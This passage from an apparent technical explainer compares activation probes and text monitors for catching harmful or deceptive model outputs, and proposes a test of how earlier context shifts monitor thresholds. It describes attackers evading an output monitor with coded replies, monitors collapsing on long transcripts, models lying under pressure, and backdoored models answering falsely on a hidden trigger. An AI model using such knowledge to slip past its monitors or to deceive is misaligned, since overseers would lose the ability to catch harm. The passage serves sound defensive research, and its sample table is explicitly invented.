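Newer text monitors still perform worse than probes. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the reasoning and predict whether the answer would be harmful. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the seven models, and was lower than the best pooled probe's for every model. The probes had the advantage of learning from thousands of labelled examples.

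Text monitors also differ in how well they handle long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven of them on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. As the transcripts got longer, two monitors lost up to 39 percentage points and fell to barely better than chance, while the other five held steady or improved. Results on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would fail.

### Combining activation and text monitors

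Some replies are harmful only in light of what came before them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that had separate monitors for the user's input and the model's output. Attackers got the model to answer in coded language, and the output monitor, which received only the reply, scored it as harmless.

The researchers replaced the two monitors with one that reads each reply together with the conversation. People paid to attack the old system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, and those attacking the new one found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate per attempt. Both counts of weaknesses are small, and the two systems protected different Claude models, but the change removes an obvious blind spot. It also made monitoring about 50% more expensive, which is one reason the researchers turned to probes.

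A probe that runs while the model writes raises a problem with labels. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one of them later turns harmful. Each conversation has a single label, so ordinary training pushes the score of the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. They first averaged the log odds over 16 tokens, and then weighted the training error at token t by

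w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score. If the scores at three points in a harmful conversation are −2, −2 and 4, the last point gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless without a penalty, and raise its score when the context gives it reason to. In a harmless conversation, the same rule heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations screens all traffic. When its score is high enough, a second monitor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text of the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

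final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text score

A probe score of 2 and a text score of −3 would give a combined score of −0.25, which is below a threshold of 0, so the text monitor would override the probe's alarm. In a month of testing on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to compute.

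The combination works partly because the two monitors make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text monitor's scores than two text monitors' scores correlated with each other. Context that moves activations along the probe's direction doesn't necessarily affect a separate model that reads the text, and the activations may still be informative when an attack's wording fools the text monitor.

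Kramár and colleagues built a similar system in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Neither system corrects every kind of drift. If context lowers the probe's score on something harmful far enough, neither system sends it to the text monitor. If context raises the score on something harmless, Anthropic's text monitor can correct the error, but the Gemini system flags inputs with very high probe scores without checking them with Flash. An operator could catch some of the misses by sending a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the text monitor, sampling more heavily from long conversations. The sample would also show whether misses become more common as the context grows.

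The published comparisons of Anthropic's probes cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how well the probes would work late in a much longer agent task.

### Scoring a reply in a fresh context

An operator can also avoid drift by removing most of the context before taking a reading. The operator copies the finished reply into a new prompt with a fixed format, runs the model on it and reads the activations from that run. Identical tokens produce identical activations, so the original conversation can affect the reading only through the copied text. This requires an extra run of the model for each reply the operator checks.

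Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, applied this method to models' stated beliefs rather than their activations. Models answered questions under pressure to mislead and rated how likely each answer was to be true. The same model then rated the answer again in a new conversation that included the question and final answer, but not the original instructions, the reasoning or the first rating. GPT-5-Nano separately labelled each answer as deceptive or not, using the reasoning and the correct answer.

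When nobody had asked for a false answer, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash assigned deceptive answers average probabilities between 0.16 and 0.56 in the fresh context, depending on the model and the benchmark. They assigned other answers between 0.77 and 0.81. The low ratings therefore didn't depend on the context where the models wrote the answers.

The original role still had some influence. In another condition, the researchers told the models to give false answers. Some replies openly gave false answers or refused, and GPT-5-Nano didn't label these as deceptive. Qwen gave them average probabilities of 0.06 to 0.57 in the original context and 0.47 to 0.94 in the fresh one, so the instruction seems to have lowered the ratings in the original context. On the same two benchmarks, ratings for deceptive replies to this instruction mostly rose too, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. In this case,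 the fresh context removed much of the role's effect while keeping most of the difference between deceptive and other answers.

The result also depends on how the researchers measured belief. When they used the probability that GLM would answer "True" rather than asking it for a rating, its deceptive answers scored between 0.57 and 0.89. On one benchmark, its deceptive answers scored almost as high as its other answers.

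Some false answers would probably escape detection in both the original context and a fresh one. Asad and colleagues tested models trained to answer falsely whenever a message contains a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name. In the original context, two of these models gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. A fresh context that includes the user's question would also include the trigger.

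The wording of the new prompt matters when the model judges its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compared models' ratings of the same output when it was presented as an unlabelled proposal, as part of the current reply, or as something the model had written a turn earlier. According to the paper's subtitle, AI monitors "go easy on themselves", so a fresh context should present the reply without attributing it to the model.

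The main drawback is that the deleted context may contain the evidence. In the backup example, only the tool result shows whether the backup succeeded or crashed. Without it, a true report and a lie have identical text, so the monitor cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's old output monitor failed on coded replies for the same reason.

An operator could keep the tool result and delete the model's earlier replies. That would preserve the evidence about the backup and remove the summary of a fraud trial that wrongly raised the score. But sometimes the only evidence is in the model's own text, such as a chain of thought that mentions a plan to hide the crash. A fresh reading may also measure something different from the original. A model reading a lie may represent it as false, whereas a deception monitor is meant to detect the state of a model telling one.

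Fresh-context readings are therefore probably most useful as a second opinion. If removing the earlier text changes the reading of a reply a lot, a person or a text monitor can check whether that text contained evidence or only a distraction.

### A test with one threshold

An operator can measure how much earlier context affects a particular monitor by placing the same final text after different contexts. For a monitor that detects lies about tool results, the final text could be a tool result followed by the model's report on it. The operator prepares 1,000 honest reports and 1,000 false ones. Each report stays next to its tool result in every context, so the correct verdict on it stays the same.

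Each report then appears after three long contexts of equal length:

- a neutral context, such as unrelated reference articles
- an on-policy context, in which the model under test has worked on an earlier task and written its own replies and reasoning
- a replayed context, in which another model has worked on the same task and its text fills the same turns

The operator formats all of them as the live system would, including any deletion of old reasoning. Before looking at the results, the operator sets one threshold on separate short examples and keeps it for every context. These results are invented:

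| Context | Honest reports flagged | Lies missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at the chosen threshold | 1% | 20% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 3% | 10% | 0.99 |
| Replayed | 3% | 10% | 0.99 |
| On-policy | 1% | 60% | 0.93 |

The neutral and replayed contexts raised all scores by the same amount. In these contexts, the monitor catches more lies but flags three times as many honest reports, and a higher threshold for long contexts would undo the change. The model's own text, however, lowered the scores of lies and did not change those of honest reports. The monitor then misses three in five lies at the threshold in use, despite an AUROC of 0.93. A test that relied on replayed transcripts, which are easier to collect, would have missed this problem.

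Contrast scores can't replace these error rates, because they cancel any shift that affects both answers equally. The neutral context is a control, like the random scores in the neurofeedback experiments, and shows how far readings move just because the context got longer. If only the on-policy context causes errors, an obvious remedy is to add such contexts to the probe's training data. The operator should then repeat the test on tasks that the training data didn't include.

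Measuring a small error rate requires a large sample. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1% would raise about ten false alarms on 1,000 honest reports, but ten false alarms would also be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Using the same reports in every context helps because the operator can count how many individual verdicts change. Running one context twice with different batch sizes shows how many would change through rounding alone.

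A weakness of the fixed reports is that the model might never have written them in that context. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that models can detect a reply that doesn't match what they were about to write. The operator should therefore also score a smaller set of reports that the model wrote freely at the end of its own tasks, using the tool results to label each one honest or false.

The choice of on-policy contexts matters as much as their number. Ordinary office tasks may produce little drift, so the set should include kinds of conversation that have caused problems elsewhere, such as role-play about the subject of the report or reasoning that excuses a harmful request. The operator should list the error rates for each kind separately, because an average over contexts could hide a failure. In *The Oversight Gap*, the average over all seven monitors declined smoothly even though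 two of them collapsed.
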